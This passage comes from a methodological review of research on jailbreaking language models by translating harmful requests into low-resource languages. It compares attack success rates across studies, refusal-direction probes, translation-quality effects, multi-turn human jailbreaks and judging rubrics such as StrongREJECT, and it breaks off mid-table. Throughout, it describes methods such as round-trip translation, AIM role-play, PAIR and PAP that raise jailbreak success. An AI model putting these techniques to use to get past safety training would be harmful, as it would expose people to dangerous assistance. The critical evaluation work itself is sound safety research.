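The two sets of rates are not directly comparable, though. Ifebi and colleagues used the WildGuard classifier to judge the replies after translation into English, and they counted every reply it did not label a refusal as a success. They first removed incoherent replies, but their filter checked only the language, characters and length, so a fluent reply that misread the prompt or one that repeated a phrase could still count as a successful attack.

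This rule may have a very large effect. Qwen2.5 7B has a rate of 96% in Swahili here, while Atil and colleagues, who counted invalid replies separately, measured 36.15% for the same model and language on the full AdvBench set. The translations may differ too, but many of the extra "successes" were probably replies that neither refused nor helped.

A similar adjustment narrows the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4. If Yong and colleagues had counted every non-refusal as a success, GPT-4's rate in Zulu would have been about 83% instead of 53%, compared with 97% for Llama. In Scottish Gaelic, the gap would still be wide, at about 55% for GPT-4 and 98% for Llama.

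To test whether the models recognized the requests as harmful, Ifebi and colleagues then trained a simple classifier for each language to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's activations. In the top three tiers, the classifier ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 85% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The activations in these tiers therefore contained information about harm even where the model seldom refused.

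They conclude that when a model fails to refuse a harmful request, it has usually recognized the harm. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's activations that controls refusals in English. Pushing the activations along it makes the model refuse. In lower-resource languages, the harm signal points in a different direction and may be too weak along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

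In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than chance in the models' later layers. This suggests the models often did not understand the requests well enough to tell which were harmful. It also casts further doubt on Llama's 100% rate in Yoruba, because a model that understands requests so poorly is unlikely to give useful answers to all of them.

### The English refusal signal in four African languages

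In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They built a dataset, LoDNA, by machine-translating an English set of unsafe requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote versions adapted to local culture.

They took the average activations for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe English prompts. The result, r, is their estimate of the English refusal direction. They calculated the same difference, d, in each African language and measured how much of the English signal it retained:

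retained signal = 100% × (d · r) / (r · r).

A value of 100% means that translated harmful prompts move the activations as far along the English direction as English ones do. Zero means no movement along it, and a negative value means movement the opposite way. The table gives results for direct translations at a layer around the middle of each model.

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
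| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |

Only Llama in Swahili retained more than 10% of the signal, at 27%. Native speakers who read the replies also found that Llama refused harmful requests comparatively well in Swahili, so the signal may be somewhat related to behaviour. But 27% is evidently not enough for reliable refusals, since Llama 3.1 8B answered 35% to 45% of the Swahili requests in Atil and colleagues' test. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results, with 27.7% for Llama in Swahili and less than 7% everywhere else.

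One weakness is that the English safe prompts came from a prompt-safety dataset and the Twi ones from a corpus of translated sentences. The difference between harmful and safe prompts may therefore partly reflect topic and style, which could make the retained signal look smaller than it is. Ifebi and colleagues avoided this problem by using matched pairs, and they also found that the signals of harm in English and in the lowest-tier languages were almost unrelated.

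Oppong and colleagues do not report attack success rates because they consider language models unreliable as judges in these languages. They calculated the probability that a model would begin its reply with one of a set of standard refusals in English or the local language. This probability averaged 1.05% for direct translations. They conclude that the models fail to start a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. That conclusion is too strong because a model can refuse in many other words, so the figure does not mean that 99% of attacks succeeded.

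The replies suggest that many failures occurred because the models didn't understand the prompts. Qwen answered some Twi prompts in French, after mistaking the language for Wolof, and produced corrupted text in Amharic. Oppong and colleagues cite one Swahili reply from Mistral as proof that the model understood a harmful request and complied, but the annotators' note beside it describes Mistral's understanding as limited. A missing refusal signal is still a plausible cause of harmful answers in Swahili, but it is less plausible in Twi and Amharic, where the models often couldn't give a sensible answer.

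### The conflict over DeepSeek

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models and also offers them through its own service. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest single-turn rates on MultiJail requests in Marx and Dunaiski's test, 13.0% in Swahili and 17.4% in Zulu. But DeepSeek's average in Zhang and colleagues' test was among the lowest, at 2.9% to 3.0%.

The choice of languages explains at most part of the conflict. MultiJail has no Zulu translation, so the 17.4% has no counterpart in Zhang and colleagues' results, but both studies include Swahili. In Zhang and colleagues' data, DeepSeek's rate averages 3% across ten languages and is highest in English. If its Swahili rate there were 13%, its English rate would be at least as high, and the other eight languages would have to average about half a percent. That is possible but unlikely.

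Chance alone is not a good explanation either. Marx and Dunaiski's percentages are consistent with 6 harmful replies in Swahili and 8 in Zulu, out of 46 in each language. With so few replies, a 95% confidence interval for the Swahili rate runs from about 6% to 26%. But if the true rate were 3%, a sample of 46 would contain six or more harmful replies only about 0.2% of the time.

Marx and Dunaiski's filtering could have made such a result more likely if the 47 prompts they kept include more of the requests DeepSeek tends to answer. At a rate of 3%, DeepSeek would give harmful replies to about nine of MultiJail's 315 Swahili prompts, and a random selection of 47 would contain one or two of them. The filter would have had to keep about six of those nine without raising the other six models' rates above 10%.

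The choice of judge matters less, at least among language models. Zhang and colleagues had two other models regrade a sample of replies. DeepSeek's rate fell from 2.79% to 1.95% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and rose from 2.84% to 3.60% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For their human labels, Marx and Dunaiski counted any information that could be considered harmful, a looser rule than Zhang and colleagues used. This rule would raise DeepSeek's rate if the model often gives vague answers instead of refusing. But GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had fairly low rates in both studies, so the rule would have to affect DeepSeek much more than those two models to explain its rate.

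The best single explanation is probably the version of the model. Marx and Dunaiski name DeepSeek-V3, first released in December 2024. Zhang and colleagues list "deepseek-chat", a name that DeepSeek's service has used for successive versions. Their other models include Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1, both from late 2025, so they may well have tested a later DeepSeek model. However, DeepSeek V3.2 scored poorly in *AIR-BENCH Live*, so newer versions are not safe in general.

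Researchers could resolve this conflict fairly easily. DeepSeek-V3's weights are public, so they could run the original version on both sets of Swahili prompts and grade all the replies by the same rule.

### Open weights, size or developer

Atil and colleagues found a clear divide between open and closed models, but they tested models from only two developers on each side. In other tests, some closed models also answered many harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 58% of those in Yoruba on *TukaBench*. In *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala. *LSR* used only 14 requests per language and added a cultural pretext to some, so the exact rates mean little, but the drop from English to Igala is large.

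There are exceptions among open-weight models too. SeaLLM-v2 did better than GPT-4 in Southeast Asian languages. In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), the newer Qwen3-Next was less susceptible to jailbreaks in Hindi and Telugu than in English. That study tested AI agents over several turns, so it doesn't show how Qwen3-Next would respond to a plain translated request. Still, Telugu was one of the worst languages for Qwen2.5, so the newer result suggests that the weakness of the 2024 models may not persist in their successors.

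Larger models were safer in some comparisons but not all. The larger Llama model was usually safer than the smaller one in low-resource languages, and on *TukaBench* Claude Opus 4.8 was much safer than Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells as its small model. But Llama 3.1 70B did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter SeaLLM-v2 did in Southeast Asian languages, although the two tests used different requests.

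The differences in safety therefore seem to depend mainly on the developer, and specifically on which languages it covered well in safety training. That would also explain why one model can be safe in Swahili and weak in Yoruba. This is an inference from the results, since developers rarely publish enough about their safety data to check it. A fair test of whether open weights themselves matter would need open and closed models of similar size, age and language ability, and the models Atil and colleagues tested were not matched in this way.

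Some of GPT-4o's advantage over Llama could come from filters in OpenAI's service and not from the model itself. A company that hosts a model can screen requests and replies with a separate system, while someone who downloads the weights can run them without one. Wang, He and colleagues point out that phones and other small devices also lack the computing power for strong filters.

In their experiments with defences, Atil and colleagues prompted each model to check its own answers for harm. This reduced Llama 3.1 70B's HarmBench rate from 38.0% to 29.5% in Bengali, from 33.0% to 17.0% in Swahili and from 49.5% to 34.5% in Telugu. The reduced rates were still far above GPT-4o's rates without the check. On Qwen2.5 7B, the same instruction raised the English rate from 11.5% to 27.5%.

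They also trained a small classifier on Qwen2.5 7B's replies to detect unsafe or invalid ones. On the other models' replies to plain requests, one version caught 89% of the bad ones, but 45% of those it flagged were harmless. A commercial filter could well be more accurate. The same uncertainty applies to both DeepSeek results, because Marx and Dunaiski used DeepSeek's own service, and Zhang and colleagues appear to have done the same. Even the 3% rate may not hold for someone running the downloaded weights.

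## How translation quality affects the result

In a translation attack, the model receives only the translated request, so translation errors can change the success rate even if the model's safety training stays the same. Three studies seem to disagree about how much this matters. Deng and colleagues found machine translation slightly more effective than human translation. Marx and Dunaiski call translation quality "the critical factor" in low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in how much harder individual prompts become to refuse in another language. Much of the disagreement comes from large differences in the quality of the translations they studied, and Marx and Dunaiski's main evidence is considerably weaker when English is used as a control.

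### Hidden intent and destroyed requests

A bad translation can raise the jailbreak's success rate by hiding the harmful intent. If a neutral phrase replaces a slang word for a crime, the request may no longer resemble those the model learned to refuse, even though the rest of it still shows what the user wants.

A bad translation can also lower the success rate, because the model can't give a useful answer to text that no longer asks for anything definite. Sometimes the error turns the request into a different, harmless question. The model may then answer properly, but a judge who has the English original in mind could still count the answer as a successful jailbreak.

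How well the model understands the translated request matters as much as how well the translator did. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* compared how often models gave harmful answers to the same requests in English and in four lower-resource languages, excluding requests for copyrighted text. When the small models it tested understood the translated request, the rate of harmful answers was about the same as in English (71.0% against 67.9%). When they didn't, the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in translation. Comprehension was tested separately from the answers, so this is a correlation, but it is consistent with models sometimes failing to give a harmful answer because they misunderstood the request.

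The same study measured how much of the language effect remains when the translations are good. The models it tested retrieved a web page for a harmful request 27.5 points more often in Igbo than in English. Among requests that passed the strictest check of meaning and intent, the difference was 23.3 points. Poor translation therefore explains some but not most of the Igbo effect, at least for the decision to retrieve a page, which comes before any harmful answer. The size of the effect also varied with the translator.

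Ifebi and colleagues deliberately degraded translations by translating each request into the target language, back into English and into the target language again. Compared with a single translation, this raised the success rate from 14% to 51% in Korean on Aya Expanse 8B and from 15% to 48% in Hindi on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest increases they report. They suggest that the extra round trip changes the wording in ways that make harm harder to detect. However, they count any non-refusal as a success, so the rate would also have risen if the round trip had ruined the requests and the models had given useless replies.

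### Measuring translation quality

Researchers who want to separate these effects need to know how good their translations are. The re-tests use several automatic scores:

- BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Only exact matches count.
- METEOR pairs up the words of two texts, accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word, and takes word order into account.
- BERTScore compares the numerical representations that the language model BERT gives to words in context, so different words with similar meanings can match.
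- COMET is a model trained on human ratings of translations, which predicts how people would rate a new one.

Suppose an original sentence reads "The nurse gave the patient two tablets after lunch." A version with "ten" instead of "two" keeps 6 of the 8 two-word sequences, although the error could be dangerous. "After lunch the nurse handed two pills to the patient" means the same as the original, but only 3 of its 9 two-word sequences match. BLEU measures this kind of overlap, so it gives the version with the wrong dose a higher score. METEOR and BERTScore penalize the paraphrase less, but they can also give a high score to a sentence with one crucial word wrong.

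The first three scores usually compare a translation with a human reference translation. MultiJail could have supplied such references for Swahili, but not for the other three languages in Marx and Dunaiski's study. Marx and Dunaiski instead translated each prompt back into English and compared the result with the original.

Back-translation can hide a bad translation or make a good one look bad. *M-GATE* (2026), in reviewing the method, notes that a faithful round trip doesn't guarantee a faithful translation in between. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of multilingual manuals for farm machinery, cites early work in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back perfect. This can happen when a system translates an idiom word for word in both directions. The backward system can also correct an error by inferring the likely original wording. Conversely, *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation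 for Quality Estimation* (2020) points out that BLEU penalizes a good translation if it comes back as a paraphrase.

Back-translation still has some value. According to *INVAR-Agri*, round-trip scores based on meaning agree well with human ratings when they compare whole translation systems, but only weakly for single sentences. In one study with physicians, back-translation caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often than automatic quality estimates did. In another study, it made 52 users of machine translation more confident without improving their translations.

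Marx and Dunaiski used round-trip translation scores to accept or reject individual prompts, although such scores are least reliable at that level. They set the thresholds at one standard deviation above each language's average on BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore, which left 47 MultiJail prompts for the single-turn test and 55 of 537 conversations for a multi-turn test.

The filter used different thresholds for each language, so it didn't make translation quality equal across them. Afrikaans had an average BLEU score of 0.67 and a threshold of 0.79, while Xhosa had an average of 0.48 and a threshold of 0.60. A prompt with the average Afrikaans scores would fail the Afrikaans filter but pass the Xhosa one on all three metrics. The Xhosa prompts in the final test may therefore be worse translations than the Afrikaans ones.

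### Human and machine translations of MultiJail

Deng and colleagues made the most direct comparison by sending GPT-3.5 human and machine translations of the same requests. The average success rate over nine languages was 10.19% with human translations and 11.15% with machine translations, a difference of about 27 successes on 2,835 translated prompts.

The difference between human and machine translation is too small to show that machine translation works better. Adding some randomness to GPT-3.5's choice of words raised the average to 11.44%, a larger change than switching translators made. The paper's more modest conclusion, that an attacker doesn't need native speakers for at least these nine languages, is well supported. The average could also hide a rise in some languages and a fall in others, and the result may not extend to languages that Google Translate handles much worse.

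Some of the human translations were also flawed. Zhang and colleagues had one native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate all 315 MultiJail prompts in their language from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent). Of the 945 translations, 40 received a 1 or a 2 and another 66 had notable problems, about 11% in total. Deng and colleagues had aimed for a pass rate above 97% when they checked a sample. The two checks may have used different standards, and Zhang and colleagues told their raters to choose the lower score when in doubt.

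Zhang and colleagues then tested whether bad translations explain the prompt-specific gaps in their item response model, meaning any extra difficulty that one prompt has in one language. The correlation between these gaps and automatic quality scores was about −0.10, so the scores account for about 1% of the variance in the gaps. With the native speakers' ratings, the correlation was −0.01.

Yet the average gap was 0.582 for prompts whose translations were rated 1 or 2, and 0.125 for those rated 4 or 5. Both findings can be true because 89% of the 945 pairs have good or excellent translations, so the correlation mostly reflects small differences among good translations. The 1% figure therefore applies to MultiJail and doesn't show how much translation quality matters for machine translations into Zulu or Hmong.

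Noise in the automatic scores may also have weakened the correlation. These scores' average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that agreement was best in Bengali, the lowest-resource of the three. But 0.29 is low, and native speakers rated no prompts in Swahili or Javanese, the two languages where prompts most often became harder to answer safely.

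### Severe mistranslations

Zhang and colleagues identified six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the largest gaps, compared with about two expected by chance. The table describes each mistranslation and gives the share of safe replies to it.

| Language | Subject of the English prompt | What the translation asks about | Prompt-specific gap | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | hot-wiring a car | warming up a car | 8.20 | 43% |
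| Bengali | selling illegal drugs | selling medicines | 5.19 | 70% |
| Chinese | hot-wiring a car | the same, less explicitly illegal | 2.41 | 88% |
| Chinese | drugging someone's drink | secretly drinking someone's drink | 1.80 | 91% |
| Bengali | drugging someone's drink | drinking someone's drink | 1.67 | 94% |
| Bengali | a nuclear attack on a country | letting a country build nuclear weapons | 1.33 | 69% |

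In most of these cases the translation error removed or softened the crime in the prompt. The models gave more unsafe replies than the English prompt would suggest, but some of those replies may have been of little use to a criminal, such as an answer about warming up a car rather than stealing it.

These errors have only a small effect on a language's overall success rate. The unsafe shares for the four Bengali prompts add up to the equivalent of 1.24 prompts out of 315, so even if the mistranslations caused every one of those unsafe replies, the Bengali rate would be at most 0.4 percentage points too high. That would matter for a model with a rate of 2% or 3%, but it can't explain Bengali's 28.25% on GPT-3.5 in 2023.

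Mistranslation doesn't fully explain the most extreme prompt either. The question about hot-wiring had one of the 15 largest gaps in seven languages, including Thai, where the gap was 7.92. But the Thai version isn't among the six severe mistranslations, so the native speaker must have rated it at least 3. Perhaps models refuse the English version unusually reliably because "hot-wire" so clearly suggests theft, and an acceptable translation has no equally familiar word.

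Zhang and colleagues looked for similar effects in 30 pairs with perfect translations and very large gaps. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some prompts referred to American institutions such as the FBI or the Social Security number. In five, the translation was accurate but seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than the original. Zhang and colleagues treat these differences as only a plausible contributing factor. The native speakers didn't rate pairs with small gaps for comparison, so it is unclear whether 12 out of 30 is unusually high.

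### Automated and human conversations

Marx and Dunaiski based their claim on a different kind of attack. They used an existing set of conversations in which people had jailbroken a model in English by spreading a harmful goal over several messages. In the automated version, they machine-translated the user's messages and sent them in a fixed order to seven models, regardless of the replies. The English success rates ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o mini, far above the single-turn rates.

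The automated rates were lowest in Xhosa and Zulu, where the models also gave more unrelated or nonsensical replies. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the low rates to poor translation rather than stronger safeguards. They report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation scores and jailbreak success.

Correlations this high were probably calculated from averages for the four languages, not from individual conversations. Recalculating them from the published language averages gives similar values, between 0.87 and 0.94. With only four data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. Translation quality also rises with the amount of text available in each language. Zulu and Xhosa have the least text of the four, so the tested models probably process them worst, and even perfect translations might have produced many useless replies.

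The experiment with human testers was meant to settle whether poor translation had made the attack less successful. Native speakers corrected the machine translation of the first message and then continued the conversation themselves. Success rates rose in all four African languages, which Marx and Dunaiski take as confirmation that it had.

However, the testers also adapted each message to the model's last reply and could send up to ten messages. English testers did the same, and the English rate rose by 15.32 points with no translation involved. If adaptation helps equally in every language, subtracting the English gain from another language's gain leaves the part that better translation might explain.

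| Language | Average BLEU | Automated | Human | Gain, in points | Gain minus English gain | Gain as share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | none | 72.73% | 88.05% | 15.32 | 0 | 56% |
| Afrikaans | 0.67 | 69.35% | 89.39% | 20.04 | +4.72 | 65% |
| Swahili | 0.52 | 62.34% | 63.33% | 0.99 | −14.33 | 3% |
| Zulu | 0.50 | 49.09% | 61.74% | 12.65 | −2.67 | 25% |
| Xhosa | 0.48 | 45.71% | 58.02% | 12.31 | −3.01 | 23% |

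Afrikaans, which had the best translation scores, gained the most and was the only language to gain more than English. If bad machine translation had been the main obstacle, the gains should have been largest in Xhosa and Zulu, where the scores were lowest.

The subtraction isn't perfect, because the English rate started higher and had less room to rise. The last column adjusts for this by dividing each gain by the largest gain possible. English testers achieved 56% of the possible gain, while Zulu and Xhosa testers achieved about a quarter, so the claim looks even weaker on this measure.

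The results also depend heavily on who did the testing. Success rates for individual testers ranged from 36.67% to 74.07% in Xhosa and from 29.17% to 78.79% in Zulu. In both languages, the least successful native speaker did worse than the automated script. Swahili had only one tester, so its tiny gain may be due more to that person than to the language.

One weak tester largely determines the Zulu result. If the rates in the table are plain averages of three testers, the middle tester achieved about 77% in Zulu, 63% in Xhosa and 91% in English. Using these middle rates instead of the averages changes the Zulu remainder from −2.67 to about +10 points, while the Xhosa remainder stays slightly below zero. The experiment therefore can't rule out a benefit from better Zulu translation.

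The paper's conclusion gives much larger gains, 28.6% for Xhosa and 30.6% for Zulu, and an overall human rate of 77.08%, which is exactly the average of the rates in a separate appendix table. In most of the languages, the appendix rates match a single tester's results. For Xhosa and Zulu they match the most successful tester, but for English they match the least successful. Using the appendix rates would shrink the English gain to under 7 points and make translation look very important. The table above uses the averages over all the testers, which give a fairer comparison.

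The automated and human tests also covered different sets of models. The automated rates are consistent with 55 conversations on each of seven models, while the human testers used only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. The models left out include Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was the most resistant, but also DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, which were among the most vulnerable, so the mismatch could have made the gains look larger or smaller.

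In a better test, native speakers would correct every message in the fixed scripts, and the corrected scripts would be sent to the same models without further changes. Any change in the results would then come from the translation. The higher share of nonsensical replies in Xhosa and Zulu is reasonable evidence that many requests did not reach the models intact, but the human experiment doesn't establish that translation quality is the critical factor.

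### Effects on a trend since 2023

The studies also found opposite patterns. In Zhang and colleagues' data, better translations tended to get slightly safer replies, while in Marx and Dunaiski's automated test, languages with better translations had more successful jailbreaks. Both patterns could be real, because the errors in a mostly good set of translations may mainly soften harmful words, while a set with many bad translations probably has more in which the request's meaning is lost. If so, moderately flawed translations would work best for an attacker, but nobody has tested a full range of translation quality on one model.

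This makes it hard to interpret a change in success rates over time, because translators and language models have both changed since 2023. The attack success rate can be written as

ASR = v × s,

where v is the share of replies that are valid and s is the share of valid replies that are successes. Better translation or better comprehension usually raises v. Better safety training lowers s.

In a re-test, an increase in valid replies can offset an improvement in safety, leaving the overall success rate unchanged. In 2023, only 33% of GPT-4's replies in Hmong were valid, and 86% of those were successful jailbreaks, for an overall success rate of 29%. Suppose that with a newer translator and a newer model, 95% of replies are valid. If safety in Hmong has not improved, the overall rate rises to 82%. If the share of successes among valid replies has fallen to 30%, the overall rate is still about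 29%, even though safety has improved a lot.

A better translator can also lower the jailbreak success rate. Correcting the Bengali prompt about warming up a car would probably lead to more refusals from the same model. A better model might work out the intent behind a clumsy translation and refuse, or it might understand a garbled request that an earlier model couldn't and answer it.

Better translation should have little effect where translation was already adequate. In Swahili, fewer than 2% of GPT-4's replies to MultiJail were invalid in 2023, so the share of valid replies can hardly rise. In Hmong and Guarani, where about two thirds of the replies to the AdvBench requests were invalid, better translation could be the main influence on the result. It isn't known how many of those invalid replies were due to Google Translate and how many to GPT-4.

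A researcher could separate the translator's effect from the model's by sending both the 2023 translations and new translations of the same requests to both an old and a new model. Comparing translations on the same model would show the translator's effect, and comparing models on the same translations would show the model's. None of the re-tests covered so far did this. Reusing MultiJail's translations, as Zhang and colleagues did, holds the translator constant but carries the old mistranslations into the new results.

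## How scoring changes the result

Two studies can send the same translated requests to the same model and still report very different success rates, because their judges count different things as success. In an extreme case from Nguyen and colleagues' October 2026 comparison of judges, a keyword list counted 144 successes in 150 tests of the four-language attack from 2023, while a judge that looked for useful answers counted 4. The two main 2023 studies used standards between these. Neither counted nonsense as a success, but neither required a successful reply to be practically useful.

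### Kinds of judge

The studies covered so far use five kinds of judge:

- A keyword list contains phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot". A reply without any of them counts as a success. The method costs almost nothing, but it accepts nonsense and misses refusals in other words. Translation probably makes the second problem worse, since a Zulu refusal may come back from Google Translate in wording that nobody put on the list.
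- A fine-tuned classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort replies. What it detects depends on the examples. Ifebi and colleagues used one, WildGuard, to find refusals and counted everything else as a success.
- Human labellers follow written guidelines, as in Yong and colleagues' study and Marx and Dunaiski's. They can notice when a fluent reply makes no sense, but they are slow, and guidelines differ between studies.
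- A model judge with a safety rubric is a general-purpose language model that reads the request and the reply and decides whether the reply is unsafe. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4 in this way, Atil and colleagues GPT-4o, and Zhang and colleagues GPT-5.2.
- A model judge with a usefulness rubric rates how much the reply would help someone carry out the request. Broomfield and colleagues used the best-known one, StrongREJECT.

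*Position* (2025), a critique of safety evaluations for language models, lists this fragmentation among the field's faults, along with a lack of manual checks.

### The StrongREJECT score

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced the rubric together with a set of 313 harmful requests. The judge model rates whether the reply refuses (1 for yes, 0 for no), and how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the last two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

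score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0 whatever the other ratings are. The instructions tell the judge to ignore disclaimers, to give the higher rating when in doubt, and to treat a reply with no specific, helpful information as a refusal.

Suppose a model answers a request for illegal instructions by advising the user to make a plan, gather materials, do the work and test the result. The reply contains no refusal phrase, so a keyword list counts it as a successful jailbreak. It also contains nothing specific, so StrongREJECT gives it 0. The table shows other replies, with invented ratings on the original scale of 1 to 5.

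| Reply | Keyword list | Specific, convincing | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General steps only | success | treated as a refusal | 0 |
| General steps and one relevant detail | success | 2, 3 | 0.375 |
| Detailed and mostly correct | success | 5, 4 | 0.875 |
| A refusal in unusual words | success | refused | 0 |

Two success rates based on StrongREJECT aren't necessarily comparable, because researchers can set different thresholds for success. Broomfield and colleagues counted any score above 0, whereas Nguyen and colleagues required more than 0.5. A reply with one relevant detail can therefore count as a success for the first team and a failure for the second.

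### The Scots Gaelic reproduction

Souly and colleagues developed the rubric after trying to reproduce one of the 2023 results. Yong and colleagues had reported a 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic on GPT-4. As an example, they had printed the opening of a reply to a request for instructions to build a weapon at home, and it looked like the start of real instructions.

Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (*How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, 2024) sent the same Gaelic request to the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 at temperature 0. They collected three replies because GPT-4's output still varies a little at that setting. They first thought the reproduction had worked, since the reply began much like the published one, but the rest was too vague to help anyone build anything. All three replies followed this pattern, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 gave similar ones.

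The reproduction supports the claim that translation got past GPT-4's refusals, because GPT-4 did answer. It also shows that a reply's opening can be a poor guide to the rest. But it covers only one of the 520 requests and gives no corrected rate for Scots Gaelic. The full reply might still count as a success under Yong and colleagues' rule, since it encourages the user and proposes some actions.

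A useful answer to a request for technical instructions also requires expertise, whereas a model can write passable misinformation without any. Misinformation was one of the topics on which the translation attack worked most often in 2023, so some of the 224 Scots Gaelic successes may have been more useful than the one that Souly and colleagues examined.

Souly and colleagues did find wider evidence that GPT-4 was less capable in these languages. In the first version of their paper, they gave it 168 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Its accuracy fell from 78% without a jailbreak to below 50% when they translated the questions into Hmong or Zulu. The drop is far larger than chance would produce with 168 questions, and it remained after they excluded replies that didn't pick a valid option. Poor translation of the questions could explain some of the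 drop.

They also tested Dolphin, an open-weight model that its developer had trained to answer harmful requests. Dolphin rarely refuses, so safety training can't explain a low score. It scored nearly 0 on requests in Zulu, which they attribute to its inability to understand the language. Comparing Dolphin's scores on a plain English request and the same request in Zulu therefore isolates the effect of comprehension.

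### Agreement with human labels

To compare judges, Souly and colleagues hired five labellers to grade replies from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Dolphin. The requests came from a 60-prompt subset of their benchmark, combined with 17 kinds of jailbreak, including translation into low-resource languages. The labellers imagined they were malicious users and graded how much each reply would help them. For each of the 1,361 replies, the researchers treated the median of the five grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the correct score.

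The table gives the results for most of the judges. Bias is the judge's average score minus the human one, so a positive value means the judge rated jailbreaks as more successful than the labellers did. The average error ignores whether a score is too high or too low. The last column shows how well the judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matches the human ranking on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse.

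| Judge | Bias | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| Model judge asked whether the reply refuses | +0.354 | 0.407 | −0.291 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness rubric | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned classifier | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |
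| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The keyword list overrated the replies by almost half the scale. Its negative correlation is a bigger problem for comparing attacks, because the jailbreaks it ranked highest tended to be the ones the labellers found least useful. The criteria a judge applies matter more than the kind of judge. HarmBench's classifier, a small model with special training, and the StrongREJECT rubric, which uses the general-purpose model GPT-4o mini, both did well.

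In the first version of their paper, Souly and colleagues explain how translated replies mislead the weaker judges. Some attacks, including translation, produce replies that sound plausible but are incoherent on a closer look. In one Hmong example, the reply repeated a garbled form of the request and offered to help with it. A person scored it 0, but the GPT-4 judge gave it the maximum score on the grounds that it showed a willingness to assist.

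In these comparisons, the labellers' guidelines and the StrongREJECT rubric both define success as useful help for a malicious user. Close agreement between the labellers' scores and the rubric's therefore shows that the rubric measures usefulness accurately, but not that usefulness is the right thing to measure. A keyword list would agree much more closely with labellers who only had to decide whether a reply was a refusal.

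The size of the bias also depends on the replies in the sample. Keyword lists add little bias in English tests where nearly every reply is a clear refusal or a clear answer, and the most where many replies are nonsense. The labellers ran out of budget before grading many GPT-4 replies and covered only 4 of the 17 jailbreaks on that model, so the validation provides little evidence about GPT-4's replies to translated requests.

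### Translation scores on later models

Souly and colleagues then scored 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B with all 313 requests. Four of the jailbreaks translated the request into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani. The most effective methods were PAIR and PAP, in which a second language model rewrites the request to make it more persuasive. Bowen and colleagues report that no other method averaged more than 0.37 on GPT-4o, so each of the four translation attacks must have averaged 0.37 or less.

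This is a loose upper limit, and the true scores may be far lower. It is also an average of graded scores, so it doesn't mean that 37% of the requests succeeded. Bowen and colleagues class translation and Base64 as "empty jailbreaks" and recommend that researchers concentrate on PAIR and PAP.

Scoring for usefulness also changes how translation compares with AIM, the role-play jailbreak. Yong and colleagues found Zulu and AIM about equally successful on GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues scored 27 jailbreaks for the first version of their paper, only AIM averaged above 0.5 on any safety-trained model, and only on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the Hmong and Zulu translations were among the worst.

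According to a footnote to that result, AIM's score on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 0 when the researchers switched from the June 2023 version to the November one, which suggested to them that OpenAI had trained the model against this type of attack. Deng and colleagues' 83.49% for Swahili with AIM comes from the June version, so a re-test a few months later might already have given a much lower rate.

### One attack under three judges

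Nguyen and colleagues tested the four-language attack on three open-weight models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B. They used 50 AdvBench requests, chosen to remove near-duplicates, and translated each into the same four languages as Yong and colleagues. After translating the replies back into English, they applied three judges:

- The keyword list counted a success if any of the four replies contained none of the listed refusal phrases.
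- The classifier came from an earlier jailbreak study and had learned from pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other for helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate scoring model first chose one of the four replies for it to judge.
- Qwen3-30B, a larger language model, followed the StrongREJECT instructions. The attack succeeded if the best of the four replies scored above 0.5.

The table gives the number of successes out of 50. For comparison, it includes the original English requests, sent once with no attack.

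| Model | Requests | Keyword list | Classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
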